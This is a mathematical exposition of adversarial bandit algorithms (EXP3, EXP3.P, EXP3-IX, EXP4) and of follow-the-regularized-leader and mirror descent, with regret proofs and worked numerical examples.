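$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_a p_t(a)\,e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t(a)}\;\le\;1-\eta\sum_a p_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_a p_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a)^2.$$

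Both sums have only one nonzero term, the one for the chosen action. The first sum is exactly $\ell_t(a_t)$, the loss that the learner suffered. The second is $\ell_t(a_t)^2/p_t(a_t)$, which is at most $1/p_t(a_t)$. Since $1+x\le e^x$, taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives

$$\ln W_{T+1}\;\le\;-\eta\sum_t\ell_t(a_t)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_t\frac{1}{p_t(a_t)}.$$

The total weight is also at least the weight of any single action $a$, so

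$$\ln W_{T+1}\;\ge\;-\ln K-\eta\sum_t\hat\ell_t(a).$$

We combine the two and divide by $\eta$:

$$\sum_t\ell_t(a_t)-\sum_t\hat\ell_t(a)\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t\frac{1}{p_t(a_t)}.$$

This inequality holds in every run, but its left side compares the learner with the estimated losses of action $a$. The last step is to average over the learner's draws. Each estimate averages to the true loss, and

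$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\frac{1}{p_t(a_t)}\Big]=\sum_b p_t(b)\cdot\frac{1}{p_t(b)}=K.$$

Therefore, for every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\ell_t(a_t)-\sum_t\ell_t(a)\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta TK}{2}.$$

The best choice is $\eta=\sqrt{2(\ln K)/(TK)}$, which makes the bound

$$\sqrt{2TK\ln K}.$$

This bounds the expected regret against an oblivious adversary, but only the pseudo-regret against an adaptive one, because the proof fixes the comparison action before averaging. When $T$ is unknown, the learner can use the decreasing rate $\eta_t=\sqrt{(\ln K)/(tK)}$, for which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

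For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the best $\eta$ is about 0.0068 and the bound is about 679, compared with 107 for Hedge under full information. The ratio is $2\sqrt K$, or about 6.3. The factor of 2 comes from using a cruder inequality than Hoeffding's lemma. The factor $\sqrt K$ comes from seeing one loss per round instead of $K$, and it enters the proof through the average of $1/p_t(a_t)$, which measures how noisy the estimates are. Roughly, the learner gets $1/K$ as much data per round, so it needs about $K$ times as many rounds to learn as much.

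The number of actions therefore matters far more than it did under full information. With a million actions and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound is 263. EXP3's is about 526,000, which is worthless because no learner can lose more than 10,000.

### Does the learner need to explore on purpose?

The original EXP3 of 2002 worked with rewards and added deliberate exploration. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ it ignored its weights and picked an action uniformly at random, so that

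$$p_t(a)=(1-\varepsilon)\frac{w_t(a)}{W_t}+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

Auer and colleagues explain that the algorithm might otherwise miss a good action whose first observed rewards are low, because it would stop trying that action and not see the larger rewards that come later. Their bound on expected regret is $2.63\sqrt{gK\ln K}$, where $g$ is any known upper limit on the total reward of the best action. With $g=T=10{,}000$ and ten actions, the bound is about 1,262, and the recommended $\varepsilon$ makes the learner choose a random action in about 366 of the 10,000 rounds. If the best action's total reward is known to be at most 1,000, the bound falls to 399.

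Exploration also limits the size of the weight updates, which the proof requires. After each reward, the algorithm multiplies the chosen action's weight by $e^{x}$, where $x$ is the learning rate times the estimated reward. If an action with probability 0.001 yields a reward of 1, its estimated reward is 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.0068, its weight would grow by a factor of nearly 900, and the quadratic approximation of $e^x$ used in the proof would be very inaccurate. Exploration keeps every probability above $\varepsilon/K$, which keeps $x$ at or below 1.

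Losses cause no such difficulty, because they can only shrink a weight. If an action with probability 0.001 has a loss of 1, its weight may drop almost to zero, but the total weight falls by at most 0.1%. The inequality in the proof above therefore holds for estimates of any size. As Orabona points out, this means EXP3 needs no explicit exploration term to come within a factor of order $\sqrt K$ of the full-information guarantee.

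With losses, EXP3 still explores, because every action keeps a positive probability and an action that the learner doesn't pick gets an estimated loss of zero, the best possible loss. If the current favourite starts to incur losses, its estimated total rises while the other totals stay the same, so the other actions regain probability. With rewards, an unpicked action gets an estimate of zero, the worst possible reward, while the favourite's total keeps growing. The two versions therefore treat unpicked actions in opposite ways, even though a loss is one minus a reward.

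### When a single run goes badly

The bound of 679 applies to the average over the learner's random draws, and a single run can be much worse. This is because the estimated loss can be very large when the learner picks an action that had a tiny probability.

An example is a game of 10,000 rounds with two actions. In the first half, action 1 loses nothing and action 2 loses 0.3 per round. In the second half, action 1 loses 1 per round and action 2 loses nothing. Action 2 is better overall, with a total loss of 1,500 against 5,000. During the first half, EXP3 rightly moves towards action 1. Each time it still picks action 2, it divides the loss of 0.3 by a smaller probability than before, so the probability of picking action 2 falls faster and faster.

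Suppose the probability of picking action 2 has fallen to 1/80,000 with 2,500 rounds of the first half left. The learner has about a 3% chance of picking action 2 again in those rounds. If it does, that pick adds $0.3\times 80{,}000=24{,}000$ to action 2's estimated total loss. In the second half, action 1's estimated total loss grows by about 1 per round and reaches only about 5,000, so the learner never returns to action 2. It loses about 5,000 in the second half, and its regret is about 3,500.

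This doesn't contradict the bound on expected regret, because a 3% chance of losing 3,500 adds only about 100 to the average, and in the other runs the learner switches to action 2 early enough. But the risk remains in longer games. For every sufficiently long game, there is a sequence of this kind on which EXP3, with any reasonable learning rate, has regret of at least $T/4$ with probability above 1/131.

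The explicit exploration used in 2002 reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Auer and colleagues note that even with it, the estimates can have a variance of order $\sqrt T$ per round, or $T^{3/2}$ over the whole game, so the regret "might be as large as $T^{3/4}$". For 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000, while $\sqrt T$ is 100.

### Biased estimates that keep the regret near its average

Both standard remedies use biased estimates that make the learner too optimistic about actions it rarely tries. The older, EXP3.P, also comes from Auer and colleagues. It works with rewards, keeps the uniform exploration, and adds a bonus of $\beta/p_t(a)$ to every action's estimated reward in each round, whether or not the learner picked it. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's version, an action's true total reward exceeds its estimated total by more than $\ln(1/\delta)/\beta$ with probability at most $\delta$.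 The learner is therefore unlikely to abandon a good action because of a few unlucky draws.

With a suitable $\beta$, the regret of EXP3.P is at most $5.15\sqrt{TK\ln(K/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A slightly different $\beta$ gives a bound that holds for all $\delta$ at once, and averaging over $\delta$ then gives a bound on expected regret. The expected-regret bound holds even against adaptive adversaries, for which the analysis of plain EXP3 bounds only pseudo-regret. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the expected-regret bound is about 2,680.

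However, this exploration increases the learner's loss. With these numbers, EXP3.P picks uniformly at random in about 5% of rounds. If nine of the ten actions always lose 1 and the tenth never loses, these random picks alone add about 450 to the loss, even if the learner recognises the good action early. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) showed that a guarantee can hold with high probability without this kind of forced exploration, which many researchers had believed was necessary.

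Neu's algorithm, EXP3-IX, differs from EXP3 for losses in one place. It adds a small constant $\gamma$ to the denominator of the estimate for the chosen action:

$$\tilde\ell_t(a_t)=\frac{\ell_t(a_t)}{p_t(a_t)+\gamma}.$$

The letters IX stand for implicit exploration. Kocák, Neu, Valko and Munos had introduced the estimate for problems in which the learner also sees the losses of some actions it didn't pick. On average the new estimate is

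$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\tilde\ell_t(a)\big]=\frac{p_t(a)}{p_t(a)+\gamma}\,\ell_t(a),$$

which is less than the true loss. The difference is negligible for an action with a large probability and substantial for one whose probability is near or below $\gamma$. Rare actions therefore look better than they are, and the learner goes on trying them somewhat more often than EXP3 would. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes this as "merely pretending to explore": explicit exploration biases the distribution from which the learner draws, while implicit exploration biases the loss estimates, and both accept some bias in return for less variance.

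For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the recommended $\gamma$ is about 0.0042. With this value, the single estimate of 24,000 in the bad run above would have been 72.

Neu also gives a short proof that the new estimates cannot add up to much more than the true losses. The first step is the inequality

$$\tilde\ell_t(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\gamma}\ln\big(1+2\gamma\,\hat\ell_t(a)\big),$$

where $\hat\ell_t(a)$ is the ordinary importance-weighted estimate. The logarithm tames large values. Multiplying by $2\gamma$, exponentiating and averaging over the draw gives

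$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[e^{2\gamma\tilde\ell_t(a)}\big]\;\le\;1+2\gamma\,\ell_t(a)\;\le\;e^{2\gamma\ell_t(a)},$$

because the ordinary estimate is unbiased. The quantity $\exp\big(2\gamma\sum_t(\tilde\ell_t(a)-\ell_t(a))\big)$ therefore has an average of at most 1 over the whole game. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds $K/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/K$. Adding up these probabilities for the $K$ actions shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

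$$\sum_t\big(\tilde\ell_t(a)-\ell_t(a)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2\gamma}\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

In the two-action game, the estimated total loss of action 2 would then exceed its true total loss by at most 636 with probability 99%. The estimate may still be far too low, but that only makes the learner try the action more often. The bias adds about $\gamma TK$ to the regret bound, which is the same order as the existing terms if $\gamma$ is half the learning rate.

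With $\eta=2\gamma=\sqrt{2(\ln K)/(TK)}$, the regret of EXP3-IX satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\;\le\;2\sqrt{2TK\ln K}+\Big(\sqrt{\frac{2TK}{\ln K}}+1\Big)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\delta$ at once. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 2,924 in 99% of runs, whereas the corresponding bound for EXP3.P is 3,431. Both figures are several times the 679 that bounds the average for plain EXP3. If the learner fixes $\delta$ in advance and tunes its parameters to it, the dependence on $\ln(1/\delta)$ improves to a square root. There is little room for further progress, since Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, prove lower bounds close to the known guarantees of this type.

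### What no bandit algorithm can avoid

Auer and colleagues also proved a lower bound on expected regret. For any learner, any $K\ge2$ and any $T$, there is an assignment of losses for which the expected regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{20}\min\big\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\big\}.$$

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this lower bound is only about 16. The constant is loose, but the bound's growth rules out any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ and depends on the number of actions only through $\ln K$, as Hedge's does. The factor $\sqrt K$ in EXP3's guarantee therefore comes from the feedback, not from a weakness of the algorithm. A different regularizer can remove the factor $\sqrt{\ln K}$. *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio* (Zimmert and Lattimore, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm with regret of at most $\sqrt{2KT}$ plus a term of order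 $K$.

The lower bound holds even when the losses are independent coin tosses and one action, which the learner doesn't know, is slightly better than the rest. This is consistent with the regret of order $\log T$ that good algorithms achieve in stochastic problems, because those logarithmic bounds apply when the distributions stay fixed as $T$ grows, so that even a small difference between actions eventually becomes obvious. In the lower bound, the difference shrinks as $T$ grows. It is of order $\sqrt{K/T}$, or about 0.03 in the example, which is just too small for the learner to find the better action reliably in $T$ rounds.

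### Competing with policies

A single action is often a poor benchmark. For a website that shows advertisements, a better benchmark is the best rule for matching advertisements to visitors. Auer and colleagues therefore introduce a list of $N$ policies, which they call experts. In each round, policy $i$ recommends a distribution $\xi_t^i$ over the $K$ actions. The recommendation can depend on anything, including information about the current visitor. The regret now compares the learner with the policy that has the lowest total expected loss on the actual sequence.

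The learner could treat each policy as an action and run EXP3 on the $N$ policies, but its regret bound would then be $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$. With 1,000 policies and 10,000 rounds, this bound exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. This approach wastes information because many policies may recommend the same advertisement, and showing it once is informative about all of them.

EXP4 (the same name as EXP3 with "using expert advice" added) makes use of this overlap. It keeps a weight for each policy and turns the normalized weights $q_t(i)$ into action probabilities:

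$$p_t(a)=\sum_i q_t(i)\,\xi_t^i(a).$$

After drawing an action and observing its loss, the learner computes the importance-weighted estimates $\hat\ell_t(a)$ for the $K$ actions, as before. It then assigns policy $i$ the loss $\sum_a\xi_t^i(a)\hat\ell_t(a)$ and reduces that policy's weight accordingly. The original version uses rewards instead of losses and again mixes in some uniform exploration.

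The proof follows that of EXP3, with $\ln N$ in place of $\ln K$ because there are $N$ weights. The noise term is still at most $\eta TK/2$. A policy's estimated loss is an average of the estimates for the actions, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The noise across all policies is therefore no greater than the noise across the actions, whose weighted second moment is at most $K$. The resulting bound is

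$$\sqrt{2TK\ln N}.$$

With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 policies, this bound is about 1,175. Neu's biased estimates also work here and give a bound that holds with high probability, but its leading term is twice as large.

Natural classes of policies can be so large that even $\ln N$ is too big for the bound to be informative. The bound is below $T$ only if $\ln N$ is less than $T/(2K)$, which is 500 in the example. If visitors fall into $M$ types, there are $K^M$ ways to assign an advertisement to each type, so $\ln N=M\ln K$ and the bound is informative for up to 217 types. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each visitor already produce more than a million types, which makes it uninformative. The class of all sequences of $T$ actions has $\ln N=T\ln K$, and its bound is larger than $T$ for every $T$. A large bound is unavoidable for this class because it contains the sequence that picks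 the best action in every round, and no learner can compete with that sequence.

Computation also limits EXP4, which as described updates $N$ weights in every round. Its running time therefore grows with $N$ itself, and a class with $\ln N=100$ is far too large to list. Large classes are practical only if their structure lets the learner compute $p_t$ without going through every policy. For example, if the class contains every way of assigning one of $K$ actions to each of $M$ types, the learner can run a separate copy of EXP3 for each type. This needs only $MK$ weights and has a regret bound of the same order.

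## How do follow-the-regularized-leader and mirror descent work?

Hedge and EXP3 shrink weights exponentially. The earlier proofs show that this rule works, but not where it comes from. It is a special case of a more general method, which chooses the point that would have done best so far, with a penalty added to keep the choice from changing too quickly. Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) and mirror descent are the two standard versions of this method. They work for any convex set of choices and also include gradient descent as a special case.

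### From convex losses to linear ones

In online convex optimization, the learner chooses from a convex set $V$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, meaning a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In round $t$:

1. The learner picks a point $x_t$ in $V$.
2. The environment, which may already know $x_t$, reveals a convex loss function $\ell_t$.
3. The learner suffers the loss $\ell_t(x_t)$.

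The regret against a fixed point $u$ in $V$ is $\sum_t \ell_t(x_t)-\sum_t\ell_t(u)$, and the learner wants it to be small for every $u$. Orabona gives the example of a learner that predicts a stock's opening price each day as a weighted sum of those from the previous $d$ days. Here $x_t$ is the list of weights, and the loss grows with the prediction error.

The losses can have many different shapes, but the learner can treat them all as linear. A subgradient of $\ell_t$ at $x_t$ is a vector $g_t$ that satisfies

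$$\ell_t(u)\;\ge\;\ell_t(x_t)+\langle g_t,u-x_t\rangle\quad\text{for every } u.$$

It is the slope of a straight line, or in higher dimensions a plane, that touches the function at $x_t$ and never rises above it. Where a convex function is differentiable, its gradient is the only subgradient. At a kink there are many: for $|x|$ at zero, every slope between $-1$ and $1$ qualifies. Rearranging the inequality and adding up the rounds gives

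$$\sum_t\big(\ell_t(x_t)-\ell_t(u)\big)\;\le\;\sum_t\langle g_t,x_t-u\rangle.$$

The right-hand side is the learner's regret in a game with the linear losses $\langle g_t,x\rangle$. A learner with low regret on linear losses therefore has low regret on all convex losses, and it needs only the vector $g_t$ in each round.

The guarantees for such a learner rest only on the inequality above. They do not require $-g_t$ to point towards smaller losses, and sometimes it doesn't. Orabona gives the example of the function $\max(-x_1,\;x_1-x_2,\;x_1+x_2)$ at the point $(1,0)$, where $(1,1)$ is a subgradient. A step of any length against this subgradient leaves $x_1-x_2$ equal to 1, so the function cannot fall below 1, its value at $(1,0)$.

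The reduction to linear losses also discards the curvature of the original losses, so it can overstate the regret. Suppose the loss is $(x-0.5)^2$ and the learner plays 1, where the slope is 1. Against $u=0$, the linear loss gives a regret of 1 for the round, although both points have a true loss of 0.25. Squared losses allow regret of order $\ln T$, as in the guessing game with numbers in $[0,1]$, but a learner that assumes only linear losses cannot guarantee better than order $\sqrt T$.

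### Why following the leader fails

The simplest rule, follow-the-leader, is to play the point with the lowest total loss so far. It works well in the guessing game because that point is the average of the opponent's past numbers, and after $t$ rounds one more number moves the average by at most about $1/t$.

With linear losses, the leader can jump from one end of the set to the other after every round. Orabona's example has $V=[-1,1]$ and losses $z_t x$, with slopes $z_t$ equal to $-0.5, 1, -1, 1, -1$ and so on. We let the learner start at 0.

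| Round | Sum of earlier slopes | Leader | New slope | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 (arbitrary) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The sum of the slopes alternates between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so the leader is always at the end of the interval where the next loss is largest. After 10,000 rounds the learner has lost 9,999, while a learner that stayed at 0 would have lost nothing.

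A small penalty for moving away from 0 solves the problem. Suppose the learner minimizes the sum of past losses plus $x^2/(2\eta)$. If the slopes so far add up to $S$, its next point is $-\eta S$, or the nearer end of the interval if $-\eta S$ lies outside it. With $\eta=0.01$, the learner alternates between $0.005$ and $-0.005$. It still moves in the wrong direction every time, but it loses only 0.005 per round, or 50 in total.

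### The two updates

FTRL applies this remedy to any convex set. The learner picks a regularizer $R$, a strongly convex function on $V$, and a learning rate $\eta>0$. It starts at the point where $R$ is smallest and then plays

$$x_{t+1}=\arg\min_{x\in V}\Big\{\sum_{s=1}^{t}\langle g_s,x\rangle+\frac{R(x)}{\eta}\Big\}.$$

A smaller $\eta$ gives the penalty more weight and makes the learner slower to move.

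In mirror descent, the learner uses only the latest gradient, and the penalty is for moving away from its current point instead of a fixed starting point:

$$x_{t+1}=\arg\min_{x\in V}\Big\{\langle g_t,x\rangle+\frac{B_R(x;x_t)}{\eta}\Big\}.$$

Here $B_R$ is the Bregman divergence,

$$B_R(x;y)=R(x)-R(y)-\langle\nabla R(y),x-y\rangle.$$

The Bregman divergence measures how far $R$ at the point $x$ lies above the tangent to $R$ at $y$. For a strictly convex $R$, it is zero when $x=y$ and positive otherwise, so it works as a kind of distance.

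If $R(x)=\tfrac12\|x\|_2^2$, the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance. Mirror descent is then projected gradient descent: the learner moves from $x_t$ to $x_t-\eta g_t$ and, if this leaves $V$, goes to the nearest point of $V$. If $V$ is the set of probability distributions over $K$ actions and $R$ is the negative entropy $\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

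$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Bregman divergences are usually not symmetric. For example, the KL divergence of $(0.9,0.1)$ from $(0.5,0.5)$ is 0.37, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.51.

The word "mirror" refers to another way of writing the update. If the new point is in the interior of $V$, the derivative of the minimized expression is zero there, which gives

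$$\nabla R(x_{t+1})=\nabla R(x_t)-\eta g_t.$$

In mirror descent, the learner maps its point $x$ to the regularizer's gradient $\nabla R(x)$, takes the step there, and maps the result back. In ordinary gradient descent, $\nabla R(x)=x$, so both mappings leave the point unchanged.

### When the two methods coincide and when they differ

The last equation shows when FTRL and mirror descent agree. If mirror descent starts where $\nabla R=0$ and never reaches the boundary of $V$, adding up its steps gives

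$$\nabla R(x_{t+1})=-\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}g_s.$$

Setting the derivative to zero in the FTRL update gives the same equation, so both methods play the same points when the losses are linear and both use the same $R$ and a constant $\eta$. Some regularizers keep the points away from the boundary because their slope becomes infinite there. Negative entropy is one, since the slope of $p\ln p$ goes to $-\infty$ as $p$ goes to zero. *Spectral Sparsification and Regret Minimization Beyond Matrix Multiplicative Updates* (2015) proves the equivalence by induction for two kinds of regularizer, including entropy, and notes that it holds for every regularizer whose slope behaves this way (a Legendre function).

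The methods can behave very differently at a boundary. For example, if $V=[-1,1]$, $R(x)=x^2/2$ and $\eta=0.5$, and the first ten slopes are $-1$ and the next ten are $+1$, both methods play 1 after ten rounds. Mirror descent updates from its current point, regardless of how strongly earlier gradients pushed against the boundary, so the first positive slope moves it to 0.5 and the fourth to $-1$. FTRL uses the sum of all slopes, which is $-10$ after the first half, so it stays at 1 until the ninth positive slope. Over the second half, the total loss is $-5$ for mirror descent and 9.5 for FTRL.

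Orabona's intuition is that mirror descent loses a lot of potential information by keeping only the projected point. In this example, keeping the old information hurts FTRL because the losses have changed permanently. If single positive slopes interrupted a long run of negative ones, FTRL would do better by staying at 1. The two methods have the same worst-case guarantee.

The methods also differ when the amount of regularization changes over time. A learner that doesn't know $T$ needs to become more cautious as the game goes on. Mirror descent does this by shrinking $\eta$, which gives later gradients less weight than earlier ones, while FTRL increases the penalty and keeps all gradients equally weighted. The difference matters a great deal for negative entropy, because the standard bound for mirror descent with a changing $\eta$ contains the largest KL divergence between the comparator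 and any of the learner's points, which is unbounded when the learner's probabilities can approach zero. The bound for FTRL with a penalty that grows as $\sqrt t$ has no such term and is only $\sqrt2$ times the one for known $T$. FTRL can also change the shape of the regularizer from round to round. Orabona therefore argues that the methods can differ even without constraints, contrary to a belief he finds common "even among experts".

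FTRL also allows regularizers that are not differentiable everywhere, whereas mirror descent needs $\nabla R$ to exist at its current point. *Unifying mirror descent and dual averaging* (2019) gives the elastic net, which combines absolute values and squares of the coordinates, as an example of a regularizer with no mirror-descent counterpart.

Kinks are useful because they produce sparse models, in which most weights are exactly zero. Suppose the learner adds a penalty of $\lambda\sum_i|x_i|$ in every round. In the natural version of FTRL, $t$ copies of this penalty accumulate after $t$ rounds, and the kink at zero keeps many coordinates there. Mirror descent stores only the current point, so it replaces the earlier penalties with linear approximations, which have no kink. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) notes that every mirror descent algorithm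 still belongs to the FTRL family, though it is usually not the most natural member. *A Unified View of Regularized Dual Averaging and Mirror Descent* (2010) had already proved such equivalences and showed that the algorithms differ in how they handle the non-smooth term. Google trained its click-prediction model with a variant of FTRL called FTRL-Proximal.

The two methods can also differ in the kind of regret they control. *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet, 2026) compares the learner with fixed points and with rules that modify its own play, such as "move every point halfway to the centre". The paper gives one such rule against which mirror descent has regret of order $\sqrt T$ while FTRL has linear regret, a difference that again comes from the boundary.

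Nemirovski and Yudin published mirror descent in 1983 as a way to minimize a single fixed function. Orabona credits four groups with inventing FTRL between about 1999 and 2006. One of the inventors was Yurii Nesterov, whose version for linear losses is called dual averaging. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) credits Kalai and Vempala with coining the term "follow-the-leader". They stabilized the leader by adding random noise to the past losses instead of a regularizer. In some special cases this noise has the same effect as a strongly convex regularizer.

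### The regret bound by convex duality

The proof for FTRL follows a single number, the convex conjugate of $R$ at the scaled sum of past gradients. (The duality here is between points and gradients. The duality between the learner's choices and the adversary's is a separate matter.) We set

$$R^*(\theta)=\max_{x\in V}\big\{\langle\theta,x\rangle-R(x)\big\},\qquad \theta_t=-\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}g_s,\qquad \theta_0=0.$$

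Multiplying the expression in the FTRL update by $-\eta$ gives $\langle\theta_t,x\rangle-R(x)$. The learner's next point $x_{t+1}$ is therefore the point that attains the maximum in $R^*(\theta_t)$.

We also need a norm $\|x\|$ for points and its dual norm for gradients,

$$\|g\|_*=\max_{\|x\|\le1}\langle g,x\rangle,$$

which ensures that $\langle g,x\rangle\le\|g\|_*\|x\|$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the sum of absolute values, $\|x\|_1$, is the largest absolute value, $\|g\|_\infty$. We assume that $R$ is 1-strongly convex, which means that it rises above each of its tangents by at least half the squared distance: for all $x$ and $z$ in $V$ and every subgradient $h$ of $R$ at $x$,

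$$R(z)\ge R(x)+\langle h,z-x\rangle+\tfrac12\|z-x\|^2.$$

**The conjugate is smooth.** Let $x$ be the point where the maximum in $R^*(\theta)$ occurs. Then $\theta$ is a subgradient of $R$ at $x$ (if we treat $R$ as infinite outside $V$), and strong convexity gives, for every $z$ in $V$,

$$\langle\theta,z\rangle-R(z)\;\le\;R^*(\theta)-\tfrac12\|z-x\|^2.$$

In words, any other point falls short of the maximum by at least half its squared distance from $x$. Now we replace $\theta$ by another vector $\theta'$, which adds $\langle\theta'-\theta,z\rangle$ to both sides:

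$$\langle\theta',z\rangle-R(z)\;\le\;R^*(\theta)+\langle\theta'-\theta,x\rangle+\langle\theta'-\theta,z-x\rangle-\tfrac12\|z-x\|^2.$$

The last two terms are at most $\|\theta'-\theta\|_*\|z-x\|-\tfrac12\|z-x\|^2$, and this is never more than $\tfrac12\|\theta'-\theta\|_*^2$. The bound no longer depends on $z$, so it also holds for the maximum over $z$:

$$R^*(\theta')\;\le\;R^*(\theta)+\langle\theta'-\theta,x\rangle+\tfrac12\|\theta'-\theta\|_*^2.$$

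**Its gradient is the learner's next point.** By definition, $R^*(\theta')$ is at least $\langle\theta',x\rangle-R(x)$, which equals $R^*(\theta)+\langle\theta'-\theta,x\rangle$. The conjugate therefore lies between this linear function and the same function plus a small quadratic term. This is possible only if the conjugate is differentiable at $\theta$ with gradient $x$. Hence

$$x_{t+1}=\nabla R^*(\theta_t).$$

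**Smoothness limits the change in each round.** We apply the upper bound with $\theta=\theta_{t-1}$ and $\theta'=\theta_t$. The two differ by $-\eta g_t$, and the gradient at $\theta_{t-1}$ is $x_t$, so

$$R^*(\theta_t)\;\le\;R^*(\theta_{t-1})-\eta\langle g_t,x_t\rangle+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\|g_t\|_*^2.$$

Adding up the rounds gives

$$R^*(\theta_T)\;\le\;R^*(0)-\eta\sum_t\langle g_t,x_t\rangle+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_t\|g_t\|_*^2.$$

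**The Fenchel–Young inequality brings in the comparator.** This inequality states that $R^*(\theta)\ge\langle\theta,u\rangle-R(u)$ for every $u$ in $V$, which is true because a maximum is at least as large as the value at any one point. For $\theta_T$ it gives

$$R^*(\theta_T)\;\ge\;-\eta\sum_t\langle g_t,u\rangle-R(u).$$

We combine the two bounds, divide by $\eta$, and use the fact that $R^*(0)=-\min_{x\in V} R(x)$:

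$$\sum_t\langle g_t,x_t-u\rangle\;\le\;\frac{R(u)-\min_{x\in V} R(x)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t\|g_t\|_*^2.$$

The numerator is at most the range of $R$, its largest value on $V$ minus its smallest. Therefore, for every $u$ in $V$,

$$\sum_t\big(\ell_t(x_t)-\ell_t(u)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\text{range of }R}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t\|g_t\|_*^2.$$

In the example where follow-the-leader lost 9,999, the regularizer $x^2/2$ has range $1/2$ on $[-1,1]$. With $\eta=0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, each of the bound's two terms is about 50, so the bound is about 100. The learner's regret was about half that.

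The proof has the same structure as the direct proof for Hedge, with $R^*(\theta_t)$ replacing the logarithm of the total weight. *Linear Coupling* (2014) also interprets the FTRL steps as ordinary gradient descent on a dual problem. As in the usual analysis of gradient descent, the smoothness of $R^*$ limits how far the function can depart from its linear approximation in one step.

### Gradient descent

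For the first special case we measure both points and gradients with the Euclidean norm. Let $D$ be the diameter of $V$, the largest distance between two of its points, and suppose that no gradient is longer than $G$. The regularizer $R(x)=\tfrac12\|x-x_1\|_2^2$ is 1-strongly convex and has a range of at most $D^2/2$, so the regret is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta TG^2}{2}.$$

The best choice is $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$, which gives

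$$DG\sqrt T.$$

Zinkevich's 2003 paper made this guarantee for online gradient descent famous, and Orabona shows that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The guarantee depends on the number of dimensions only through $D$ and $G$.

Zinkevich studied two versions. In the "lazy" one, the learner adds up all the gradients and projects the result onto $V$, which is FTRL. In the "greedy" one, it projects after every step, which is mirror descent. The duality proof covers the lazy version. For the greedy version there is an equally short argument, based on the fact that projecting onto $V$ never increases the distance to a point $u$ of $V$:

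$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|_2^2\;\le\;\|x_t-\eta g_t-u\|_2^2=\|x_t-u\|_2^2-2\eta\langle g_t,x_t-u\rangle+\eta^2\|g_t\|_2^2.$$

If the learner does much worse than $u$ in a round, the middle term is large and the learner ends up closer to $u$. The distance can't fall below zero, so the learner can't keep doing much worse. Solving for $\langle g_t,x_t-u\rangle$ and summing over the rounds gives the same bound. The general proof for mirror descent replaces half the squared distance with $B_R(u;x_t)$.

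The formula for $\eta$ also has the right units, a check that Orabona recommends. If $x$ is a length in metres, a gradient is in units of loss per metre, so $\eta$ must be in square metres per unit of loss for the step $x_t-\eta g_t$ to make sense. The formula $D/(G\sqrt T)$ has these units, but a rule such as $\eta=1/\sqrt T$ does not. Under that rule, switching from metres to kilometres would make the coordinates 1,000 times smaller and the gradients 1,000 times larger, so each step would be a million times too long.

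### Exponential weights again

For the second case, $V$ is the set of distributions over $K$ actions, and $g_t$ is the list of the actions' losses $\ell_t(a)$. The regularizer is the negative entropy. Write $L(a)$ for the total loss of action $a$ so far, so that FTRL minimizes

$$\sum_a p(a)L(a)+\frac1\eta\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a).$$

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must change nothing to first order. This means that $L(a)+\tfrac1\eta\ln p(a)$ is the same for all actions, and hence

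$$p(a)\;\propto\;e^{-\eta L(a)}.$$

This is Hedge with a uniform prior. The exponential function appears because it is the inverse of the logarithm in the entropy.

Negative entropy is 1-strongly convex in the norm $\|p\|_1$ by Pinsker's inequality. It varies from $-\ln K$ for the uniform distribution to 0 for a distribution that puts everything on one action, so its range is $\ln K$. The dual norm of the gradient is the largest loss in the round, which is at most 1, so the general bound becomes $(\ln K)/\eta+\eta T/2$.

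The direct proof for Hedge gave $\eta T/8$ for the second term. We can recover it by subtracting $1/2$ from every loss. The probabilities always sum to 1, so this changes neither the learner's choices nor its regret, but the largest absolute loss is now $1/2$. Its square is $1/4$, which turns $\eta T/2$ into $\eta T/8$.

The conjugate of the negative entropy is $R^*(\theta)=\ln\sum_a e^{\theta(a)}$. At $\theta_t$ it equals the logarithm of Hedge's total weight, up to the additive constant $\ln K$. The direct proof uses the fact that the total weight is at least the weight of any single action, which is a case of the Fenchel–Young inequality.

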